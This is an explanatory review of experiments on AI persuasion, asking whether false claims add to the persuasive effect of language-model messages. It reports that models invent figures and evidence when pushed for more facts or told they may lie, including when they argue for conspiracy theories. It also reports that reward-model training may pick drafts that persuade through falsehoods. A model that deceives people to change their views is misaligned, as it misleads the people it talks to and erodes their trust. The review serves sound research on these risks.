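# Whether false claims make language model messages more persuasive

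## What it means for a false claim to add persuasive force

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's opinions. Researchers have instructed them to argue for a policy, a candidate or a conspiracy theory, and have found that a conversation of a few minutes noticeably moves the average participant towards the model's side. While arguing, the models also misstate figures, misreport research and sometimes invent evidence. We can't conclude from this that they persuade people by misleading them, because a persuasive message can contain false claims that add nothing to its effect. There is much stronger evidence that persuasive models make false claims than that those claims make the models more persuasive.

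### Persuasion up, accuracy down

The largest body of evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which reports three experiments on British adults. The experiments used 19 models to argue for 707 positions on British politics, such as cutting carbon emissions to zero by 2050 or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In total, 42,357 people took part, but the sample is 76,977 because some are counted more than once.

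The team tried eight prompts. In one, they told the model to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they asked it to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or listen patiently before arguing. The most effective was the "information prompt", in which they told the model to lead with evidence, data and research findings that the participant was unlikely to know. It also made the models less accurate. The table gives averages from the third experiment, first under the other seven prompts and then under the information prompt.

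| Model | Fact-checkable claims per conversation | Share of claims rated accurate | Persuasive effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Within each row, persuasion rises as the number of claims rises and the share of accurate claims falls. The pattern is much less consistent between rows. Under the information prompt, Grok-3 made the most claims and got more than half of them wrong, yet it persuaded people less than GPT-4.5 did.

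Training had similar effects. In one method, which Hackenburg and colleagues call reward modelling, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. Among the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. OpenAI trained the March 2025 version of GPT-4o differently from the August 2024 version, and the later version was 3.50 points more persuasive and 12.53 percentage points less accurate. Training the open-source models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations was an exception. It made them 4.89 percentage points more accurate and had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness.

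Finally the team looked at what happens when everything that helps persuasion comes together. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt and training should persuade best. In these, attitudes moved by 15.9 points, against 9.4 in the average conversation. The models made 22.5 fact-checkable claims per conversation against an average of 5.6, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate against 16.0%. (An earlier preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), put the figures for the most persuasive conversations at 22.1 claims and 29.7%.)

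The most persuasive conversations contained about seven false claims (30 per cent of 22.5) and about sixteen true ones, while the average conversation had roughly one false claim and five true ones. Either the additional false claims or the additional true ones could have moved people, so these numbers leave the question open. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the falls in accuracy, on their own, are consistent both with false claims persuading people and with false claims merely accompanying whatever does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), several of whose staff worked on the study, warns in its public summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, that the findings do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. It suggests that a model pressed for ever more facts may run out of reliable ones.

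### How researchers measure persuasion

In the 2025 experiments, each participant read a policy statement and answered three questions on scales from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the score for the second answer and combined the three into one attitude rating. The participant then wrote a few lines explaining their view, chatted with a model for two to ten turns (seven turns and nine minutes on average), and answered the same three questions again.

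Software randomly assigned each person a model and a prompt. It also assigned some people to a control group, which had conversations about non-political topics such as dogs or working from home. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the group the models tried to persuade minus that in the control group, adjusted for people's initial ratings.

The control group corrects for drift in the ratings. People who have just written out their reasons for a view may answer differently the second time even if no one has argued with them, and subtracting the control group's change removes that drift. Because thousands of people are assigned at random, the groups start out alike on average, in ways the researchers measured and in ways they did not, so a lasting difference between them must come from the conversation.

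Other studies compare people only with their own earlier ratings. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) reused the information prompt, the attitude questions and 60 of the issues from the 2025 experiments with a much newer OpenAI model and 1,500 British adults. Among participants who saw no label or warning, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points from before the chat to after it. This is good evidence that the prompt still works, but the figure isn't directly comparable with the 15.9 points above. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not subtract the change in a group that heard no argument, and they deliberately chose issues on which persuasion had worked well in the earlier experiments.

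### How researchers count and score claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used language models to check the claims because there were too many to check by hand. First, GPT-4o read each message and listed every fact-checkable claim, meaning a specific statement that could be tested against evidence. They told it to leave out common knowledge and to include the country, date and source so that each claim made sense alone. This produced 466,769 claims. A second version of GPT-4o, with access to web search, then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and gave a short explanation with links.

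To check the scores, the team hired two professional fact-checkers to assess 198 of the messages. The fact-checkers' average ratings correlated closely with the models' results, at 0.87 for the number of claims in a message and 0.84 for their accuracy (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking, 0 none). The two fact-checkers agreed with each other less, at 0.78 and 0.67, so this is about as close a match as one could hope for.

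Still, all 198 messages in the validation came from one model, the August 2024 GPT-4o, which was among the most accurate in the experiments; the large falls in accuracy happened in other models. The team also chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would. And the correlation only measures whether the checker ranks messages as people do. A checker that scored every claim ten points too low would get the same correlation but report too many false claims.

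The count of false claims also depends on the cutoff for accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues call a claim accurate if it scores above 50 on a 0–100 scale. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, use the same scale but a different checker, a search-connected model from Perplexity. If one study set its cutoff at 50 and another at 40, a claim that scored 45 would count as inaccurate in the first and accurate in the second. The two studies' percentages would then not be comparable, even if their checkers gave every claim the same score.

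The checker rates each claim separately, so a model's omissions don't lower its score, and changing the cut-off cannot fix this. An argument made entirely of true statements picked to favour one side can score 100.

### Cause, by-product and mediator

Suppose a teacher picks half the class by lot and tells them to write longer essays in the next exam. Those pupils make more points, so they get better marks. They also make more spelling mistakes, because they write more words. The additional points are a *mediator*, a variable through which the instruction raised the marks. The spelling mistakes are a *by-product*. They rose along with the marks, but the marks would have been just as high without them, and perhaps a little higher. Someone who saw only the marks and the mistakes would find that pupils who made more mistakes got better marks, and might wrongly conclude that the mistakes helped.

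The information prompt plays the same role as the teacher's instruction. Because it was assigned at random, we can say with confidence that it caused both the additional persuasion and the additional inaccuracy. But the false claims were not assigned at random, so we cannot say that the inaccuracy caused the persuasion. The models produced those claims along with everything else the prompt changed, including many true claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found no positive link between inaccurate claims and persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims, but this is a weaker test than assigning false claims at random.

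False claims can also be a mediator for part of the effect and a by-product for the rest. For example, an invented statistic that addresses someone's main doubt might change their mind, while a wrong date in the same message does nothing.

### Deleting, replacing and correcting

To test whether a false claim adds persuasive force, researchers can remove it, replace it with a true one, or leave it in and tell readers afterwards that it was false. These tests can give different answers about the same claim.

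Take an invented message arguing that a town should build a cycle lane on its main road. It makes three claims.

1. A similar lane in the next town cut injuries to cyclists by a fifth. (True.)
2. A regional grant would cover most of the cost. (True.)
3. Shops along the next town's lane saw their sales rise by 40%. (False: sales hardly changed.)

Suppose there is also a true claim about the shops that the writer could have used, namely that most of the shopkeepers along the lane now want to keep it. Four groups of residents each see a different version of the message, and their support for the lane rises by the following made-up amounts.

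| What readers see | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 9 |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 7 |
| Claims 1 and 2, and the true claim about shopkeepers | 9 |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3, then a notice that claim 3 is false | 8 |

The *deletion comparison* is between the first and second rows. The message loses two points when the false claim is removed, so the claim was adding two points of force. The *replacement comparison* is between the first and third rows. The difference is zero, so the writer gained nothing by saying something false, since an honest sentence would have been just as persuasive. Both results are correct. The first matters for designing a filter that strips false sentences out of chatbot replies, and the second for judging whether honest persuaders are at a disadvantage.

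Deleting claim 3 removes a falsehood but also makes the message one claim shorter, so the drop in persuasion doesn't by itself show that the falsehood mattered. If deleting the grant instead would also have lowered persuasion by two points, then the sales figure added force as any other claim would, not because it was false. A fair deletion test therefore also needs a version that drops a true claim. The number of other claims matters too, because in a conversation with 28 claims, deleting any single one may make no visible difference, even if deleting ten would.

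A problem with replacement is that the result depends on which true claims are available. If the only true thing to say about the shops was that their sales hardly changed, the honest version might gain 7.5 points, and the falsehood would have added 1.5. Whether falsehood helps will therefore vary with the conclusion, how many good true arguments exist for it, and whether the persuader knows them.

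The *correction comparison* uses the last row. Readers who saw the notice end up one point below readers who saw the false claim without the notice, and one point above readers who never saw the claim, so the correction removed only part of the claim's effect. A correction's effect can also be larger than the amount the false claim had added, because residents who learn that the writer got the sales figure wrong may start to doubt the grant and injury figures too. Their support could then fall by four points, although the false claim had added only two.

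### True claims, true conclusions

So far this section has discussed whether the claims in a message are true, which is separate from whether the conclusion they support is true. For example, the flag does seem to ripple in the film of the Moon landing, and people use this to argue that the landing was a hoax. Someone might well try to prove that the landing was real by saying that you can see the astronauts' flags from Earth with a good telescope, which is false.

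Most of the conclusions in the 2025 experiments could not be fact-checked, because whether the UK should lower a tax or build a railway depends on values as well as facts. The accuracy figures from those experiments cover only the supporting claims, so they don't show whether it is easier to persuade people of something true.

Research on conspiracy theories addresses that second question more directly. Costello and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue either that it was true ("bunking") or that it was false ("debunking"). The debunking model was usually arguing for the correct position, though they note that not every conspiracy theory is false. Its claims were also more accurate. In the experiment that used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, debunking claims scored an average of 79 out of 100 for accuracy,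 and bunking claims scored significantly lower.

This means that a simple comparison of bunking and debunking changes both the truth of the conclusion and the accuracy of the claims. If debunking had turned out far more persuasive, the reason could have been that its claims were true, or that a true conclusion has more good evidence behind it. Separating these effects requires a model to argue for a false conclusion using only true claims, or for a true conclusion using some false ones.

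## The view that false claims are a by-product of saying more

The researchers who documented the fall in accuracy lean towards the view that falsehood itself does not make messages more persuasive. On this view, people change their minds when they hear many relevant facts, so a model that makes more factual claims persuades better but also makes more errors. David Rand, a computational social scientist who co-wrote the 2025 study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." He explained in 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* that a model pushed for more and more facts starts with accurate ones, runs out of them and then makes things up.

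On this view, increasing the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, true or false (its *claim density*), makes the conversation more persuasive and also raises its error rate. If both effects are real, persuasion and inaccuracy will rise together even if the false claims persuade no one. The evidence for the effect on persuasion is much better than the evidence for the effect on the error rate.

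### Counting claims across eight prompts

For each of the eight prompts in the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the number of claims the models made and participants' final attitudes, then fitted a line through these averages, pooling four rounds of conversations. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.23 to 0.38. The information prompt produced the most claims and the most persuasion, 2.29 points more than a bare instruction to be persuasive. Prompts to appeal to moral values, or to listen at length before arguing, were less persuasive than the bare instruction.

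Averaging by prompt is useful because the number of claims in a single conversation depends partly on the participant. A curious person asks for more evidence and may also be easier to persuade. Random assignment keeps such differences between participants from biasing the prompts' averages, but the prompts may also have changed other things, such as the tone or the kind of evidence. The correlation between density and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

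Persuasion also rose with how much participants said they had learned from the conversation, a measure that didn't depend on a model counting claims.

Newer models may make even more claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave the information prompt to a newer model, which made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the 2025 study. They suggest that the model explains the difference, but the 0.70 is an average over all eight prompts and many small models, so the prompt could explain it just as well.

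### Where the 44% comes from

Conversations differed in the prompt, the model, its training and whether it had information about the participant. Hackenburg and colleagues used a two-stage analysis to find out how far claim density accounts for persuasion across all these combinations.

In the first stage, the researchers trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the number of claims in a conversation from the experimental condition alone (the study, model, training method, prompt and personalisation). They split the data into parts and predicted the counts in each part with a forest trained on the others, so that no conversation was used to predict its own count. In the second stage, they used a linear regression to predict participants' final attitudes from the predicted claim counts, the participants' initial attitudes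 and the study they were in. Like averaging by prompt, using predicted counts removes the part of the count that depends on the participant.

A regression comes with a figure called R², the share of the variation in the outcome that it accounts for. On its own this figure is not much use here, because people's final attitudes depend heavily on their initial ones. The team therefore compared three regressions. The baseline regression left out the predicted claim counts, and the density regression included them. The upper-bound regression also included a second random forest's direct predictions of how far each condition would move attitudes, so it captured roughly everything that the conditions could explain. The share of the explainable variation that goes to density is then:

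(R² with density − R² of baseline) ÷ (R² of upper bound − R² of baseline)

To take made-up numbers, if the value were 0.600 for the baseline, 0.611 with density and 0.625 for the upper bound, density would account for 0.011 of the available 0.025, or 44%. The real figure was also 44% across all conditions, and 75% among the models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had trained themselves.

These percentages describe differences between conditions, and do little to explain why one person changed their mind and another didn't. They also include the effects of anything that rises with density. If conditions with more claims also had more confident prose, the analysis would count the effect of the confidence as an effect of density. The number of false claims rises with density too, so a 44% share is compatible with false claims causing some of the persuasion or none of it.

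### Slowing a model down

A more direct test is to limit how much a model can say while it uses the same strategy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, as part of a contest between AI and human persuaders. Participants in Britain each discussed one of ten policy positions by text, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a model. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The models, using the information strategy, beat these debaters by 4.6 points.

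The models also wrote far more than the debaters. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. In a second study, the team matched some of the models to the debaters' pace by delaying each reply and telling the models how long to make it. Some models wrote more than the target length and others wrote less, so the team reset the target every day to bring the overall average close to the debaters'.

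| | Unrestricted models | Models at human length and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 |
| Delay before each reply | Under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 |
| Persuasive effect | About 13.9 points | 4.2 points lower |

The limit cut the number of claims by two-thirds and persuasion by about 30%, or 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5). It also eliminated the models' lead over debaters who had returned for eight hours of coaching.

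The limit changed more than the number of claims, though. Participants rated the slowed-down models about 11.8 points lower, out of 100, both for the strength of their arguments and for how much participants learned from them. They also felt less understood (by 6.8 points), enjoyed the conversation less (by 6.4) and found the model more human (by 7.5). Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for the density account because the two ratings about information fell the most. That is reasonable, but waiting a minute and a half for each short reply could lower persuasion in other ways, such as by giving people time to think of objections.

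Length could also explain the differences in persuasion, since the number of words and the number of claims fell together. When the team put both into one statistical model, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words was. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the team could no longer detect an advantage for AI persuaders.

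These results suggest that each additional claim adds less than the one before. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim, well below the 0.30 per claim in the 2025 study. The 2026 analysis uses the logarithm of the claim count, so each doubling adds a similar amount. In the slowed-down comparison, a doubling added about 2.6 points.

Claim density does not fully explain persuasiveness either. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made four or five claims per conversation. They were as persuasive as the slowed-down models, which made twelve.

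### Taking the facts out

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues told the model to argue without facts but did not change the length of the conversation. They worked with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 elections in the two countries. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a model that argued for one of them.

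The researchers measured the gap between people who had heard the case for one candidate and people who had heard the case for the other. This gap combines two persuasive effects in opposite directions, so it isn't comparable with an effect measured against a neutral conversation. With an ordinary fact-based prompt, the gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. When the researchers told the model to keep things general and avoid facts, the gap shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland, to about 4 and 2 points. In Poland, they also tested a model that ignored the participant's own views and another without the usual advice on how to argue. Neither change made a detectable difference.

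Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found a similar result in a different setting. They recruited 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, rating it 82 out of 100 on average. GPT-4 tried to talk them out of it, and the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the model argues with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
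| Just-the-Facts | They told the model to inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Overt | They warned participants that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Concise | They told the model to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 |
| No Facts | They told the model to persuade without evidence, counter-arguments or reasoning | 3.8 |

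Only the No Facts version did clearly worse than the baseline. Some of its 3.8-point drop in belief may be drift, because in a second study belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted with a model about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

Both no-facts prompts banned more than facts. Lin and colleagues told the model not to use rational argument, counter-evidence or alternative explanations, and Costello and colleagues ruled out reasoning as well. The debunking model used stories and metaphors instead. These experiments therefore compare a normal argument with something that is hardly an argument, so we can't tell how much of the loss in persuasiveness came from removing facts and how much from removing reasoning.

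For the question of false claims, the bigger limitation is that the prompts removed true and false claims together. The drop of 5.9 points in Canada could come from losing the true ones, the false ones or both. Lin and colleagues found that the messages without facts scored 4.7 points lower out of 100 for accuracy than the ordinary ones in Canada, and about the same in Poland. The Canadian models became both less persuasive and less accurate, the reverse of the usual pattern. That makes sense if persuasion depends on how much evidence a message offers and accuracy varies for other reasons.

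The debunking experiment comes closer to separating the effect of false claims from the effect of making more claims. The model was usually arguing for the true side, so most of the claims that the No Facts prompt removed were probably true. If so, true claims can account for most of the persuasive effect when the persuader has plenty of them.

The result for the Concise version is hard to explain if persuasion depends only on the number of claims. This version halved the length of the conversations, from 1,226 words to 588, and cut the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7, yet people's belief fell by slightly more than in the baseline. At 0.30 points per claim, removing 8.5 claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points, but the results are consistent with a reduction of at most about 1.5. The 0.30 rate comes from a different topic and different participants, so it may not apply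 here. A model may also drop its weakest claims first when it has to be brief. In that case, the claims it adds when someone asks for more persuade less than the ones it starts with, and according to Rand, those later claims are the most likely to be false.

### Do models run out of true things to say?

A model that makes more claims will make more false ones even if its error rate stays the same. In the 2025 study the error rate rose too, so the additional claims were less accurate than the rest. About a fifth of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were inaccurate under the other prompts. The information prompt added around 18 claims per conversation, and judging from the averages, nearly half of those seem to have been inaccurate.

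We would expect this if the model was running out of good material, but there is another possible explanation. The information prompt called for findings that the participant was unlikely to know, and obscure findings are easier to get wrong than famous ones. A model could make such mistakes in its first message.

If models use up their good facts first, their accuracy should fall as a conversation goes on. In a related experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues found that accuracy instead rose by about 5.6 points out of 100 with each successive message, mainly because the models arguing for Donald Trump started out so inaccurate. This result doesn't refute Rand, because the prompt asked for a fact-based case but not for as many facts as possible. Still, the idea that models run out of good facts remains a guess about why the errors appear. The density account doesn't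 depend on this guess, since it only requires that the errors come from the same pressure that produces the additional claims.

### A by-product can still change minds

One objection to this view is that it explains how false claims get into a message but not how they affect the reader. Even if they are a by-product of saying more, they could still affect how persuasive the message is.

The objection is good, and the evidence for density strengthens it. If more claims mean more persuasion, a false claim should help too, unless readers notice the falsehood and discount it. Readers mostly don't seem to notice. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

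The most persuasive conversations in the 2025 study contained 22.5 claims, of which about seven were false. If each claim adds 0.30 points, deleting the false ones would remove about 2 of the 15.9 points of persuasion. If each doubling of the claim count adds 2.6 points, deleting them would remove about 1.3. These are rough estimates, not measurements, and both assume that a false claim persuades as much as a true one. On that assumption, deleting the false claims would make the conversations less persuasive, but replacing them with true ones would make no difference. Rand's remark about lies and truth concerns replacement, so the objection doesn't refute it. The objection does rule out reading "by-product" to mean "harmless".

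The false claims might still add nothing to a message's persuasiveness. How plausible this is depends on why the number of claims matters, which Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't settle. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener. In that case, most claims have no effect on any given person, and the false ones could easily be among them. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and a false claim adds to that impression as well as a true one does.

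Training is a harder problem for this view, because reward modelling will tend to select a draft reply if a striking false statistic makes it more persuasive. The false claim is then in the message because it persuades. Among the open-source models, reward modelling added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, the added claims account for about 0.35 of those points. The rest must have come from what the replies said or how they said it, and a count of claims can't show whether the selected drafts had better true claims or more striking false ones.

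## The view that true and false claims persuade equally

The estimate that false claims accounted for one or two of the 15.9 points in the most persuasive conversations assumes that a false claim persuades people as much as a true one. Some researchers think this is roughly right, because people chatting with a model can't look up each statement as it arrives and so respond to anything that looks like a fact. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a revised and extended version of their paper on conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) call this kind of persuasion "truth-blind from the receiver's side".

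Even if true and false claims persuade equally, lying can help the side with worse evidence, because it has fewer true claims to use. Suppose two models each have room for 20 claims. A model arguing a strong case with 30 true claims available gains nothing by inventing more. A model arguing a weak case might have only 8 true claims. If each doubling of the claim count adds 2.6 points, as in the length-and-speed experiment, inventing another 12 would gain it about 3.4 points.

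### Counting accurate claims separately

The most direct evidence comes from the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion between 13 groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If only accurate claims changed people's minds, including the inaccurate ones should have weakened the prediction rather than improved it. The researchers also report that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly linked to persuasion.

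The equal-persuasion view also fits the 2025 study, which found no positive link between inaccurate claims and persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims. If false claims persuade as much as true ones, then the number of false claims doesn't help predict persuasion once we know the total.

Thirteen groups are enough to show that persuasion rises with the number of claims over a wide range. The researchers fact-checked 179 to 1,717 conversations in each group, so the averages are fairly precise.

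The gap between 89% and 75% is less certain. If every group had been equally accurate, the number of accurate claims would have been proportional to the total number of claims, and both would have predicted persuasion equally well. The gap therefore comes from groups with unusually high or low accuracy, and there can't be many of those among 13. By a standard approximation, a figure of 75% from 13 groups is compatible with a true value from about 36% to 92%. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that range suggests, because the accurate claims are part of the total, but one very persuasive and very inaccurate model could still produce much of the gap.

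Such a model would differ from the others in more than accuracy. For example, it might write more clearly or choose arguments that suit the listener better.

### What readers notice

The correlation between inaccuracy and participants' ratings of whether their partner had lied was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in those ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to people's sense of having learned a lot.

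People might have missed false claims because the claims came quickly. The unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, or roughly one claim every 23 seconds. Participants also had to read the rest of each message and write replies in that time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate the claims and think of counter-arguments.

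But the question about lying is a narrow measure of what people notice. People can spot a mistake without concluding that their partner made it up, and those who dislike being argued with may suspect a lie where there isn't one.

People can also check claims after the conversation ends. When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Even if true and false claims were equally persuasive at first, the effect of the false ones could have faded faster.

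### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If people can't tell true claims from false ones, a model should be able to argue for a false conclusion about as well as for a true one. Costello and colleagues tested this in their first two bunking and debunking experiments. People took part only if they rated their belief in their chosen theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, and the researchers explicitly allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, and the second used the standard version.

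In the table, a claim counts as false if the fact-checking model scored it below 40 out of 100. The percentages cover only claims that supported the side the model was arguing for.

| Model and task | Share of claims false | Change in belief towards the model's side (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, bunking | 26.5% | 13.6 |
| Safeguards removed, debunking | 11.8% | 12.1 |
| Standard, bunking | 22.8% | 11.9 |
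| Standard, debunking | 4.5% | 12.9 |

The standard model made false claims about five times as often when bunking as when debunking, but it changed people's beliefs by a similar amount. Bunking did 1.5 points better than debunking in the first experiment and 1.0 point worse in the second, and both differences could easily be due to chance. The interval for the second experiment runs from 3.6 points in favour of debunking to 1.7 in favour of bunking, so a small advantage for either is still possible. These figures are averages, and debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief.

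In the first experiment, participants even rated the bunking model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and gave it higher scores for telling them things they had not heard before (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). But they had all picked a theory that they found partly believable, and as Costello and colleagues point out, the bunking model supported their judgement while the debunking model challenged it. This, rather than a failure to notice false claims, may explain the ratings.

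A later experiment with 1,272 people used four models from different companies. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence, and some invented a great deal.

| Model | Share of bunking claims false | Bunking effect (points, with 95% interval) | Debunking effect (points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) | 17.1 (12.8 to 21.4) |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) | 18.5 (14.1 to 22.9) |
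| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) | 25.3 (19.4 to 31.1) |

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, made few false claims (3.6%), but it can't be compared with the others because it usually either refused to argue for the theory or argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

Among the other three, the models that made a larger share of false claims were less persuasive. This is only weak evidence against falsehood being an advantage in itself, because three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and the intervals overlap. The models also differ in their writing, their choice of arguments and probably the number of claims they make, and Google upgraded the Gemini model partway through the experiment.

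Compliance accounts for part of the pattern too. Claude argued for the theory in 97% of its bunking conversations, Grok in 94% and Gemini in 88%, and the averages in the table include the conversations where they didn't. If those conversations lowered belief by 14 points, as GPT-5.2's did on average, the effects in the remaining conversations would be about 24 points for Claude, 23 for Grok and 20 for Gemini. The order would stay the same, but the gap between Claude and Gemini would shrink from 7 points to 4.

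### An assistant that is always wrong

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and people may have reasons for liking them that have nothing to do with the evidence. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions that have right answers. In their first three experiments, American undergraduates answered 30 questions with two options each, mostly about physics, probability and general knowledge. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and drops it in the pool. (It goes down.)

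Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned it an answer to argue for, authorised it to lie, and warned the students that it might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the right answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

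The table shows how many students adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Average confidence in own answer to the fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Advisor right four times | Advisor wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 23% | No | 90% | 89% |
| 95% | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 95% | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an advisor that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. The ten-point difference in the last row could be due to chance. With feedback, the students learned to discount the bad advisor, though 61% of the unconfident ones still took its advice after four wrong answers in a row.

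Jones and colleagues also tested whether the advisor was more persuasive when its answer was right. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, the advisor argued for the right answer about half the time. It persuaded 76% of students when its answer was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The second experiment also showed no advantage for right answers in the fifth conversation.

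The result changed when people were confident. A fourth experiment used GPT-5 and older participants recruited online, and the researchers later pooled conversations from all four experiments. The models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for a right answer and 71% when arguing for a wrong one. In the statistical model, the gap was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when their first answer was right.

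The gap may partly reflect compliance, since the models sometimes gave up on a wrong answer during the conversation. Excluding those conversations left the overall advantage for true answers just short of statistical significance but strengthened the link with confidence. A comparison in the third experiment also suggests that true answers gained something from the arguments. In the early conversations without feedback, the advisor persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when its answer was right and 48% when it was wrong. When it gave an answer without any argument, right answers did no better than wrong ones (25% against 32%).

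The claim that readers can't detect falsehoods is therefore too strong. In the second experiment, even students who got no feedback rated the always-wrong advisor as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But they followed both equally in the fifth conversation. They seem to have noticed some of the errors without becoming more cautious.

The equal-persuasion view fits these results well when people know little about a question, and less well when they have good reason to be sure of the answer. Most positions in the political experiments fall between these two cases. Few people know the statistics on facial recognition, for example, but many have views about the police. The students who did the puzzles also had no financial incentive to be right, and in the first experiment they spent an average of just over a minute on each conversation.

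### True claims for false conclusions

The experiments on conspiracy theories and puzzles compare true conclusions with false ones, but the equal-persuasion view is about individual claims. A model can argue for a false conclusion mostly with true claims. In the first two conspiracy experiments, roughly three-quarters of the bunking claims were not labeled false. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose in the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy. It rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, not far below the averages for all bunking conversations.

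Bunking and debunking could have been equally persuasive even if the false claims had persuaded nobody. If both kinds of conversation contained the same number of claims and the false ones had no effect, each remaining claim would have to be about 35% more persuasive when bunking than when debunking to produce the effects observed in the first experiment, and about 14% more in the second. This is plausible because participants said the bunking model gave them more new information.

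The puzzles come closer to comparing true and false claims. The models made false statements in 94% of the conversations where they defended a wrong answer and in 7% of those where they defended a right one. Unconfident students followed wrong answers as readily as right ones, even though the arguments for the wrong answers usually contained falsehoods. But Jones and colleagues had chosen questions that people often get wrong, and students got only about half of them right at the start. The wrong answers may already have seemed plausible to students, in which case the claims made for them may have added little.

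The researchers also used a language model to label what the advisors did in each conversation, then looked for links with success. Outright false statements showed no clear link. This is a weak test, because the analysis adjusted for whether the advisor's answer was true, which almost completely determined whether the advisor made false statements. The odds of success were about 50% higher when advisors made misleading statements, but human raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

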